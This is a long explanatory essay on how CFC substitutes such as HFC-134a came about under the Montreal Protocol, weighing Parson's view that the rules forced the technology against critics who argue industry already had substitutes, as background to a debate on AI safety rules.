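# CFC substitutes and the case for technology-forcing AI safety rules

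## What did the CFC controls require, and what is a technology-forcing rule?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in air conditioners, spray cans, plastic foams and cleaning fluids for electronics. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs, and within five years they had agreed to phase them out completely.

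Scholars still disagree about how industry came to have replacements in time. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that governments agreed to the cuts before anyone had demonstrated workable replacements, and that the threat of the cuts made DuPont and rival chemical firms develop some. Others say that industry already had the substitutes, or expected to profit from them, and that this made the treaty possible. The question has come up again in debates on artificial intelligence (AI), where some argue that strict safety requirements would produce safer AI in the same way. Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a substitute to have "existed" in 1987, which is partly a question of chemistry.

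### What CFCs did, and why they were hard to replace

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used fluids such as sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire. Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, looked for a stable, non-toxic, non-flammable refrigerant that boiled between 0 and −40 °C. McLinden and Huber (2020) recount in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* that his team went through the periodic table and eliminated every element whose compounds were toxic, unstable or too hard to vaporise, which left eight elements. Commercial production of CFC-12 began in 1931.

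The stability that made CFCs safe in kitchens also made them useful in many other products. Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, traces their spread from insecticide sprays in the Second World War to personal-care aerosols, then in the 1960s to plastic foams (CFC-11) and car air conditioning (CFC-12), and later to solvents for electronic components (CFC-113). World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked in 1974 at over 700 million kilograms.

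Some of these uses were much easier to give up than others. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999) puts over half of CFC production in "lower-value" products, mostly aerosols, for which alternatives were available but nobody had much reason to seek them. For refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents, people at the time recognised few alternatives. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) puts cosmetic and convenience sprays at about 58% of CFC sales in 1976.

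Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was hard because improving one property of the molecule tends to worsen another. Hydrogen makes a compound more likely to burn, but a compound with no hydrogen lasts for decades in the air. McLinden and Didion (1988), in *Search for Alternative Refrigerants*, found that these trade-offs vary systematically with molecular structure, and that the most promising replacements still came from the same broad chemical family as CFCs.

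The damage to ozone comes from the same stability. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the lower atmosphere and nothing there breaks them down, so they eventually reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then splits off a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and reacts with another ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy a great many.

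Replacing chlorine with hydrogen in a CFC reduces the molecule's chlorine content and adds a carbon–hydrogen bond, which lets reactive gases in the lower atmosphere break down most of the compound before it reaches the ozone layer. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) illustrates this with CFC-12. Replacing one of its two chlorine atoms with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine.

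| Compound | Formula | Chlorine atoms | Lifetime in the air | Ozone-depleting potential (CFC-11 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | CF₂Cl₂ | 2 | 102 years | 0.86 |
| HCFC-22 | CHF₂Cl | 1 | 12 years | 0.03 |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | 0 | about 5 years | 0 |

The figures for CFC-12 and HCFC-22 come from Willi and colleagues. Both HCFC-22 and HFC-32 do far less damage to the ozone layer than CFC-12, but HFC-32 is flammable. Manufacturers had sold HCFC-22 since 1936, but it boils about 11 °C lower than CFC-12. It therefore works at higher pressure, so nobody could simply use it in a machine built for CFC-12.

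### The rules, 1974 to 1992

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. American consumers switched to pump sprays and roll-ons before their government acted, and aerosol sales plummeted, according to *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate* (2012) by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that later sued over CFCs. In May 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to end nonessential uses of CFCs as aerosol propellants. The EPA's rule took effect in October 1978, and a matching FDA rule covered sprays made after mid-December of that year. Canada, Sweden, Norway and Belgium also banned CFC propellants, while the European Economic Community settled for a 30% cut from 1976 levels.

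In October 1980 the EPA announced a plan to freeze emissions from the remaining uses, but it never completed the rule. In 1983 it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further. By 1986 growth in other uses had brought world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 nearly back to its 1974 peak.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate in research and exchange information, but did not limit emissions. Two months later, British scientists reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. The negotiators of the next treaty, the Montreal Protocol, still had no proof that CFCs were to blame. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalls that most scientists then considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly, and that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, were too costly or were unfeasible.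 Benedick was the chief US negotiator and had good reason to remember the opposition as strong, but the European position is on record.

Twenty-four nations signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. For five CFCs it set this schedule, measured against each country's 1986 level:

- from July 1989, a freeze
- from July 1993, a cut of 20%
- from July 1998, a cut of 50%

The limits applied to production and to consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. Both were measured as weighted totals, in which a kilogram of CFC-11 counted as 1.0, a kilogram of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a kilogram of CFC-115 as 0.6. A country could cut whichever compounds it liked as long as the total fell, so no single use of CFCs had a deadline. HCFC-22 was not limited, because it did much less harm and looked like a possible substitute. Developing countries with low consumption could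 delay compliance by ten years.

In London in 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a phase-out of CFCs by 2000. They also labelled HCFCs "transitional substances", which countries had to report but did not yet have to limit. In Copenhagen in 1992 they made the CFC deadline earlier and scheduled a much later phase-out for HCFCs. The chemistry review *Repurposing of F-gases* gives the final CFC dates as 1996 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones.

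Cuts in some countries would have achieved little if factories elsewhere had made up the difference. Article 4 of the Protocol therefore restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those countries. Within three years they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and would then ban imports of those too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, chiefly electronics.

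The trade limits pressed countries to join the treaty by threatening their exports of products containing CFCs. As Nangle points out, the CFCs in a product are worth very little compared with the product itself, so a country that stayed out to keep its cheap CFCs put far more valuable exports at risk. The threat had less force against the poorest countries, which exported few such goods. The limits also protected chemical companies in member countries, because a rival could not set up outside the treaty and undercut them in the main markets. Dugoua credits the trade limits with making the agreement binding, which gave firms a credible signal that CFCs would become more and more costly to keep.

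### Forcing and following

A technology-forcing rule is a binding requirement that firms cannot meet at acceptable cost with the technology ready when regulators set it, so they have to develop something new. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define it more strictly as a standard "that cannot be met with existing technology". The definition here includes cost because firms with enough money can meet many standards with what they already have, even if only by shutting down operations. Such rules also need a delay before they take effect. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, gives the example of a refrigerator efficiency standard that is slightly beyond what is feasible when it is announced and takes effect only some years later.

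A technology-following rule sets the requirement at a level that existing technology already reaches. The American aerosol ban fits this description. Pump sprays, roll-ons and other propellants were already on sale before the EPA proposed anything, and the agencies exempted uses they judged essential. Dugoua calls such measures "zero-cost unilateral moves" that needed no significant research. That is a little too strong, since companies had to redesign products and some alternative propellants are flammable, but nobody had to invent a new chemical.

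The standard example of forcing comes from cars. In the early 1960s California followed existing technology, requiring a pollution control only after regulators had certified two devices that worked at reasonable cost. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, note that this perversely gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own progress. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not meet the state's standard until 1967. Regulators certified four devices from independent firms that June, and by August the carmakers had announced a better solution of their own for 1966.

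Congress wrote a technology-forcing rule into the 1970 Clean Air Act. Carmakers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90% from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year (EPA, *Decision of the Administrator*, 1973). The Act allowed a one-year suspension if the industry could not comply, and the EPA granted it. Most carmakers nevertheless fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models. In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) examined patents and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response to the American car standards of 1970 to 1998.

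Whether the Montreal Protocol was technology-forcing or technology-following depends on the country and the year. It was partly technology-following for a government that had not yet banned CFC aerosols, because switching to pump sprays could provide a good part of the 50% cut. The United States had already used that option before the 1986 baseline, so its cuts had to come from refrigeration, foams and solvents, though some of those cuts were cheap too. Dugoua likens the problem, as seen from 1987, to a cost curve that starts low and flat, with recycling and more careful use, and then becomes steep and uncertain.

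The London phase-out left no choice about which uses to spare, and on paper it is the most clearly forcing of the three decisions. UNEP records that between the London and Copenhagen meetings, experts identified substitutes in every sector, enough for a near-complete phase-out between 1995 and 1997. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties chose a date within that range. They were by then setting controls based partly on technology that already existed, though the treaty's earlier steps may have prompted its development.

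People were already describing the CFC limits as technology-forcing in 1990, when the environmental lawyer Alan Miller presented them as a model at a conference. The economist Alvin Klevorick (1990, in *Technology Forcing*) replied that taxes on CFC emissions, subsidies for reducing them or research grants could have worked just as well, and that a badly chosen standard would have wasted resources. His objection is consistent with the claim that regulation produced the substitutes, but it means that success under a strict standard is weak evidence that the standard was the best tool.

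### Three stages of readiness

Whether a rule forces technology or follows it depends on what was ready when governments adopted it, and "ready" can mean at least three things. A *candidate compound* is a chemical known to be a plausible substitute, though nobody has yet tested it fully, made it affordable or fitted it to a particular use. A *workable production process* is a way to manufacture that chemical in quantity at a tolerable price. A *qualified substitute* is a replacement that has passed safety tests, can be made at scale and works in a given use.

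HFC-134a, which eventually replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners, was known decades before it reached the market. McLinden and Huber trace it to the chemical literature of 1936 and to a 1959 patent that mentions it as a possible refrigerant. By 1977, a decade before the Montreal Protocol, a manufacturer had identified it as a possible CFC replacement. Willi and colleagues report that firms tested it in the 1970s but did not produce it commercially until after the Protocol.

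Dugoua lists cost-efficient production at large scale among the main technical challenges. A process that works for a small laboratory sample can be too expensive for a factory because it wastes feedstock or ruins the catalyst. Dugoua describes the substitutes as "new-to-the-industry" compounds, which chemists had long known but companies had not learned to make and use.

Even once the gas was available, qualifying HFC-134a for use took further work. The mineral oil that lubricated CFC-12 compressors does not mix with HFC-134a, so engineers had to find new lubricants, as well as hoses and seals that the refrigerant and its new lubricant would not damage. According to UNEP's chronology, industry consortia began joint toxicity studies of the substitutes only after 1987. The first refrigerators and car air conditioners with HFC-134a reached the market between 1990 and 1992.

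A chemical also has to qualify separately for each use. HCFC-22 had been on sale as a refrigerant for half a century when the FDA approved it for fast-food foam packaging in 1988. A substitute does not have to resemble a CFC or even be a gas. In January 1988, AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a water-based cleaner made with plant terpenes. They expected that it could replace half of all CFC-113 use.

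Two people who disagree about whether substitutes existed before the treaty may therefore both be right, if they mean different stages or different uses. At the end of 1992, HFC-134a was a qualified substitute in kitchen refrigerators but not yet in asthma inhalers.

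## How does Parson explain the arrival of CFC substitutes?

Parson argues that chemical companies worked on CFC substitutes when they expected regulation and stopped when they did not. He summarized this argument in 2011 after the environmental magazine Grist asked him whether alternatives had been readily available when governments adopted the ozone rules. He replied that their ready availability was one of several things "everyone knows" about the case that are simply wrong. He makes the argument in more detail in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, using interviews and archives.

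### Research that stopped and restarted

After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen HCFCs and HFCs that might replace CFCs. Over the next few years, DuPont, ICI, Allied, Atochem and a few other producers confirmed that there were possible ways to make these compounds, and measured basic properties such as vapour pressure. DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a in 1980, though the process was not necessarily affordable.

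In Parson's paraphrase, DuPont reported in 1979 that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle, but that each had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much and would need ten years of research. Most people concluded that the effort to develop them would probably fail, which Parson thinks was the impression DuPont wanted to give.

Soon afterwards the prospect of regulation faded. The EPA never completed the freeze it had announced in October 1980, and DuPont and the other producers ended their research. Parson's 2011 statement dates the change to 1979–80, but his book, as Dugoua cites it, dates the end of the research to around 1981, which fits the EPA's timetable better. Producers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote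 that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive" (quoted in Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

Maxwell and Briscoe also give a scientific reason for the halt. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, so DuPont may have become less worried about CFCs. But if the research had ended by about 1981, those reports can at most explain why nobody restarted it.

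The threat came back after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. In mid-1986 the EPA held a workshop and asked DuPont to present what it knew about alternatives. According to Parson, DuPont repeated its 1979 message because it had done no more research since. This time most people took it to mean that some of the compounds would probably be usable after several years of work and at a higher price. Parson attributes this new interpretation to skilful spin by environmental advocates and EPA officials.

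That can't be the whole explanation, because DuPont's own estimate changed too. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that alternatives could be on sale in volume in "roughly five years" given the necessary incentives. That is half the 1979 figure, though DuPont had only reviewed and updated its earlier work. The shorter estimate probably reflects what the company now expected to spend on the problem more than anything new its chemists had learned.

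DuPont revived its research programme that year. The stop and restart are the best evidence for Parson's causal claim. The candidate compounds were much the same in 1979, 1983 and 1986, and they were always more expensive than CFCs, but the prospect of regulation changed, and research fell and rose with it. If producers had had their own reasons to develop substitutes, they should have continued the research in the early 1980s. Consumer pressure does not explain the pattern either. It had driven CFCs out of American spray cans but, as TU Delft's *Innovation by Disaster* points out, had not affected their other uses.

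DuPont itself blamed the lack of progress on missing incentives from both the market and regulators. That was a convenient excuse for five idle years, but it is consistent with what the company did. The evidence is still only one halt and one restart, by a handful of firms that were all watching the same events.

### The threat and the treaty

Parson credits the threat of CFC cuts with starting the research. The signing of the Montreal Protocol cannot have started it, because producers had resumed work on substitutes more than a year earlier. The new research also hadn't produced anything by the signing that could have made the treaty possible. Parson finds no major breakthrough in any major use of CFCs before March 1988. DuPont and other American producers had cautiously accepted something like a freeze in 1986, but throughout the negotiations they protested that they had never agreed to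 a 50% cut and that the alternatives were unproven.

On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review led by NASA, published new findings of ozone loss. Within weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though it had very little to replace them with. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. HFC-134a looked promising but had not passed its safety tests. DuPont had recently begun a two-year animal test of another compound, meant to replace a CFC solvent in electronics, and the compound proved highly toxic well before the test ended.

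Parson describes DuPont's announcement as a panicked reaction to the science, while Falkner considers it more calculated. DuPont could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did, but in Falkner's account it chose to get ahead of the stricter rules it saw coming, hoping to help design an orderly phase-out. On either reading, DuPont committed itself before it had a qualified substitute for refrigeration and before any treaty contained the limits it expected, though its target date of 2000 gave it some time.

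The signed treaty still made a difference because it set dates for a rule that had only been a possibility, and it bound DuPont's competitors as well. According to Falkner, DuPont's spending on alternatives rose to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The company's own total for the years after the treaty is $500 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). This probably includes factories as well as laboratories.

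The signing of the treaty probably mattered more to the companies that used CFCs than the threat of it had. Most of them had stayed out of the ozone dispute until then, and some waited afterwards for the chemical producers to solve the problem.

The two effects are hard to separate more exactly than this, because after September 1987 firms were preparing both for the cuts already agreed and for deeper ones they expected. Parson writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article for *Issues in Science and Technology*, that sophisticated firms respond to the rules they anticipate as well as to those in force. This is plausible, but it makes his theory harder to test, because almost anything a company does ahead of a rule can count as anticipation. The early 1980s are the most useful check, since few people then expected a rule and work on substitutes stopped.

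### From candidate compounds to products

Between late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up two joint programmes, one to test the toxicity of the new compounds and one to study their environmental effects. Sharing the tests saved each firm from repeating the same animal studies, but the firms still competed over how to manufacture the chemicals. In 1988 people in the industry did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

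Producers take a large risk when they build a factory for a new refrigerant that nobody has promised to buy. When HFC-134a had neither regulatory approval nor a commercial producer, carmakers reduced this risk by jointly announcing that they would adopt it as soon as it was available. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, credit this pledge with giving producers the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. This is an insider's account, since Stephen Andersen worked on many of these projects.

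Parson attributes the substitutes to many advances from early 1988 onward, each of which made a particular chemical work in a particular application, and insists that there was no single breakthrough. In some uses, CFCs were replaced without a new chemical.

### Electronics firms and CFC-113

Solvent uses of CFC-113 made up about 16% of world consumption of the controlled CFCs, according to UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), and electronics was the largest of these uses. Soldering a circuit board requires flux, which cleans the metal so that the solder sticks. After soldering, manufacturers used CFC-113 to wash off the flux residue, which could corrode the board.

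The industry had long argued that it could not easily manage without CFC-113, and the claim was believable. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications. Chemical producers warned that CFC-113 would be much harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12.

Some electronics firms looked for other alternatives to CFCs. AT&T announced a terpene cleaner in January 1988, and other companies washed their boards with water or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no washing. No-clean soldering uses a flux whose residue is mild enough to leave on the board. Andersen and colleagues recount that it came partly from engineers at Ford's São Paulo factory, who had made a less corrosive flux from local plants. AT&T, Nortel and the EPA organised a cooperative to speed up this kind of work, and military officials dropped the specifications that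 required CFCs.

World consumption of the solvent CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Most electronics firms had begun to give up CFCs while the chemical industry was still searching for a replacement. Falkner thinks the firms could move quickly because the solvent was a tiny part of a finished product's value and they did not depend on close relations with the chemical companies. They were also used to changing their processes.

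The timing supports Parson, since a substitute appeared soon after the treaty for a use that had looked among the hardest to replace in 1987. But AT&T can hardly have developed its cleaner in the four months between the signing and the announcement, so some of the work must have begun when cuts were still only a threat. Embarrassment may also have helped, because in 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council had publicly named AT&T as one of America's largest CFC emitters. The speed of the change suggests that a lack of interest had partly held firms back, and that the prospect of cuts made them look for options they could perhaps have found earlier.

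By contrast, the refrigeration and air conditioning sector at first increased its use of ozone-depleting chemicals under the same treaty, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Its manufacturers worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant. Falkner uses such contrasts to argue that regulation alone cannot explain the pattern and speed of the change, and that "technology-forcing" is too simple a description. He is right about the pattern. The threat of cuts explains why firms began to search for substitutes, but it does much less to explain where they looked or how quickly they switched.

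### How the expert panels supported deeper cuts

Before 1987, governments that wanted to restrict CFCs had no good answer when industry said it could not be done. The people who knew most about the alternatives worked for the companies facing regulation. Two major American studies in 1979 relied largely on information from industry, and both concluded that large cuts were not feasible.

The Montreal Protocol required regular expert reviews, and in October 1988 governments set up four panels to carry them out. The technology panel brought together 110 experts from 22 countries in separate groups for refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses. Most came from companies that used CFCs. Until 1990, the organisers excluded experts from the CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction.

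According to Parson's 2002 article, companies now sent their best people because each company had to meet the 50% cut, and a panel could bring more expertise to the problem than even the largest firm could assemble alone, with protection from antitrust law. The members also had competing interests, so anyone who exaggerated the merits of one technology faced equally expert colleagues who favoured another or would have to pay for the one being promoted. Parson adds that where companies thought they could still block further controls, they took little serious part and the reports were weak.

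The estimates changed enormously in ten years. Parson's article gives the 1979 figures, and UNEP and Falkner the later ones:

| Year | Assessment | How far CFC use could fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Rand Corporation | 25% at most, at any price (US only) |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 50% at most, at any price (US only) |
| 1989 | UNEP technology panel | 95–98% by 2000 |
| 1991 | UNEP technology panel | Virtually all, between 1995 and 1997 |

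The comparison is inexact because the worldwide figures include European aerosols, which were easy to replace, but aerosols alone could not account for a difference this large.

In its 1989 estimate, the panel also assumed that the HCFCs and HFCs then being tested would prove safe and go on sale, though the final toxicity results were at least two years away. Several companies had already started building factories based on early results. So when the London phase-out was agreed in June 1990, important substitutes had a production process but had not yet passed toxicity testing. The year before, President Bush had backed a phase-out by 2000 only "provided that safe substitutes are available".

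By 1991 the panel expected consumption in 1992 to be half its 1986 level, three years ahead of the schedule agreed in London. Soon afterwards, governments agreed on an earlier deadline in Copenhagen. Parson describes a cycle in which the first cuts led firms to innovate, the panels reported what had become feasible, and governments then tightened the cuts, which led to more innovation. He writes that private efforts stayed so far ahead of the rules that the rules almost looked superfluous.

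Falkner credits industry with more of the initiative than Parson does, because the leading producers had accepted an eventual phase-out before the panel first reported. The two accounts differ mostly in where they start the story. Corporate commitments came after the 1987 cuts but before the 1990 phase-out.

### What replaced CFCs, and what it cost

In 1989 the technology panel forecast that by 2000 HCFCs would take up to 30% of the CFC market and HFCs another 10%, with other products and processes covering the remaining 60%. In retrospect, Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting substances switched to fluorinated chemicals such as HFCs. Other technologies, better containment and ending some uses altogether accounted for the other 85%. Their figure covers all ozone-depleting substances, including the halons in fire extinguishers, so it does not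 directly test the forecast, but both estimates put new fluorinated chemicals in the minority. A dispute about whether DuPont already had HFC-134a therefore concerns only part of the market, though that part, refrigeration and car air conditioning, had the fewest other options.

The speed of the change caused problems. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, when about 140 million American cars still had air conditioners that needed them for repairs. The US government had to ask the company to keep making them for another year, which embarrassed both.

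A larger problem was the choice of HCFCs. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable, but governments and industry wanted substitutes that worked in existing designs and largely ignored the warnings. Producers who had invested in HCFCs then had a reason to defend them. At Copenhagen the American delegation, after lobbying by chemical and air-conditioning firms, won permission to use HCFCs in large buildings until 2030. Governments shortened the HCFC phase-out schedule in 1995 and again in 2007.

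HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming. IGSD (2014), an environmental policy institute, warned that unchecked growth in HFCs could add as much as 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to phase them down as well.

Some of this was avoidable. Hydrocarbon refrigerants do not harm ozone and have little warming effect, but they are flammable, and manufacturers had rejected them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build ten refrigerators that used them. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already settled on HFC-134a.

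Still, waiting for a better substitute would have meant using CFCs for longer, and CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A kilogram of CFC-12 causes nearly six times as much warming as a kilogram of HCFC-22. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances was preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction the Kyoto Protocol on climate change aimed for in its first period.

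## Did industry already have the substitutes?

Parson's critics make several claims that are easy to confuse, and only some of them conflict with his chronology. Some say DuPont backed limits on CFCs because it expected to profit from more expensive substitutes. Others say it already had the substitutes, perhaps in secret, or that the world could have cut CFC use sharply in the 1970s with what was already on sale.

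### DuPont's reasons for backing limits

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont by the mid-1980s. When Americans gave up CFC spray cans, producers had more factories than they needed and could not raise prices, which barely changed in real terms for over a decade. DuPont also gave its largest customers big discounts. European firms kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

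In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of the ozone research. They found that growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried, and senior managers agreed that production should not rise further. Maxwell and Briscoe think the managers also saw a commercial opportunity. A cap would make customers worry about future supplies of CFCs and look for alternatives. Few firms could make the alternatives, which would therefore sell at higher margins, and DuPont expected its research laboratories to give it an advantage. Refrigerator makers had little reason to resist, since the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

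This does not mean that DuPont had a finished product. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the replacements its scientists identified in the late 1970s all proved too toxic or too costly, and they call its later progress "limited". They also say that a market for the substitutes depended on government intervention, which agrees with Parson's view that nobody would have sold them without a rule.

Maxwell and Briscoe disagree with Parson about DuPont's motives. Parson told Grist that American industry accepted mild limits in 1986 because of the scientific evidence and "not a bit" because of alternatives. DuPont officials gave a similar account of their 1988 decision to stop making CFCs, and one testified that nobody had discussed its financial effects that week. The officials had an obvious reason to say this. But Maxwell and Briscoe offer little direct evidence of what managers were thinking in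 1986, beyond the fact that the company stood to gain. DuPont could have acted on both the science and its commercial interest, especially as CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

DuPont's expectations were also partly wrong. Electronics firms abandoned CFC-113, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress then taxed the extra profits that producers could make from scarce CFCs.

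### The rumour of a secret breakthrough

When DuPont changed its position in 1986, European producers suspected it had made a technical breakthrough. Parson traces the published version of this story to a 1993 paper in *International Environmental Affairs*. He says its two authors interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, and "uncritically repeated" what they heard. According to the executives, DuPont had a secret substitute, and the American delegation pushed the treaty through to help DuPont against European competitors. Parson does not name the paper, but his description fits James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner's "Green Consciousness or Dollar Diplomacy?".

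ICI's executives had little way of knowing what was happening in DuPont's laboratories, and they had a commercial reason to see the treaty as an American trick. Four years later, Maxwell and Briscoe reported the breakthrough only as something the Europeans had feared.

DuPont's preferences also count against the rumour. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its officials wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. A company with a substitute ready and its rivals far behind would probably have wanted a faster ban, although DuPont also had to consider customers with expensive equipment that ran on CFCs.

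### What the patents show

Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar of science policy, answered Parson in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011). He pointed out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a process for making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after the signing of the Montreal Protocol. In Pielke's view, DuPont backed regulation mainly because it saw an economic opportunity, which existed only because the company had substitutes.

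The 1980 process was made public in a patent, so it cannot have been the secret breakthrough, nor did it put DuPont far ahead of its rivals. *Manufacture of Halogenated Hydrocarbons* (Darragh, 1982) describes a process for HFC-134a that ICI had first filed in Britain in May 1977. It passed certain CFCs and hydrogen over a palladium catalyst at 200 to 450 °C. That December, Allied Chemical filed a patent on a refrigerant blend of two related compounds, which *Constant boiling mixtures* (Ostrozynski, Lund and Magid, 1979) calls "potentially environmentally safe".

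Several companies therefore had candidate compounds and laboratory methods well before the treaty, but an industrial process needs much more. The best run in Darragh's small glass reactor gave a product that was about 96% HFC-134a. The largest run fed 5 kilograms of raw material an hour through a steel tube 5 centimetres wide, and only a quarter of the product was HFC-134a. That run used a cheaper mixture, much of which was not meant to react, so the low figure does not mean the method failed. But nobody could tell from these runs what a full-sized factory would cost.

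DuPont was still working on how to make HFC-134a after the treaty. *Gas-Phase Fluorination Process* (Manzer 1992), first filed in February 1988, describes an "improved process" that starts from a different chemical. A year later the company filed another method, Gumprecht's *Process for Manufacture of 1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane*. These filings show that DuPont had not settled on a final method, but they do not prove that the 1980 process was useless, because companies also patent improvements to processes that already work.

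Published estimates of the substitutes' cost vary widely. DuPont's 1979 estimate was at least twice the cost of CFCs. Dugoua, citing Parson's book, gives two to five times, and Maxwell and Briscoe give a projected selling price of five to ten times the cost of CFC-11 and CFC-12. These figures may refer to different compounds, and a selling price includes profit.

### Could the world have acted in the 1970s?

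Willi and colleagues ask what governments could have achieved by acting in 1975 with technology that was already available. One of the authors is McFarland, who had helped to change DuPont's position in 1986. They go through each CFC and estimate how much of its use other products could have replaced:

- In aerosols, 97% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 could have gone.
- In closed-cell foams, such as insulation, use of CFC-11 could have fallen by half.
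- In refrigeration, HCFC-22 could have replaced 20% of CFC-12 from 1980.
- In solvents, all use of CFC-113 could have stopped.

They also assume that better servicing could have cut the remaining production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by a quarter. With these changes, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would have peaked about 20% lower and returned to the 1980 level about 20 years sooner, though the Antarctic ozone hole would still have formed.

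The aerosol estimate is convincing because North America had made nearly the same change by 1978. Some of the other estimates depend on later inventions. For solvents, Willi and colleagues cite AT&T's terpene cleaner of January 1988, which could replace only half of CFC-113 use, and a water-based method that Digital Equipment Corporation gave away in 1990. Their examples for car air conditioning and foam date from 1989. They describe these as "feasible substitutions accomplished rapidly once motivated by the Montreal Protocol", which is close to Parson's argument. They also assume that HCFC-141b was available for minor uses from 1980, but Dugoua lists only HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b as already in production.

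The study leaves out HFC-134a because nobody produced it commercially before the treaty. Its findings therefore support the view that governments could have made large cuts early with existing products, mainly by ending CFC aerosols, but they do not show that industry could have done without CFC-12 in most refrigerators and car air conditioners.

### Facts and words

Much of the quarrel between Parson and Pielke is about what counts as a substitute. For HFC-134a, the stages of readiness separate the points on which they agree from those on which they do not:

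| Stage | Position in September 1987 | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate compound | Chemists had known it for decades | Nothing |
| Workable production process | Firms had patented laboratory methods but had no commercial production | How close the methods were to being affordable |
| Qualified substitute | Toxicity tests were unfinished and no refrigerator on sale used it | Whether anyone could fairly call it "available" |

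When Parson says that alternatives were not available, he means that nobody had shown them to work in a major use of CFCs. Pielke counts a compound with a patented process as a technological advance that helped to "grease the skids" for policy. Both statements are true. In *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (Pielke 2012), he goes further and writes that substitutes were "already available" in 1986. HCFC-22 and alternatives to spray cans were available then, but a qualified replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators was not.

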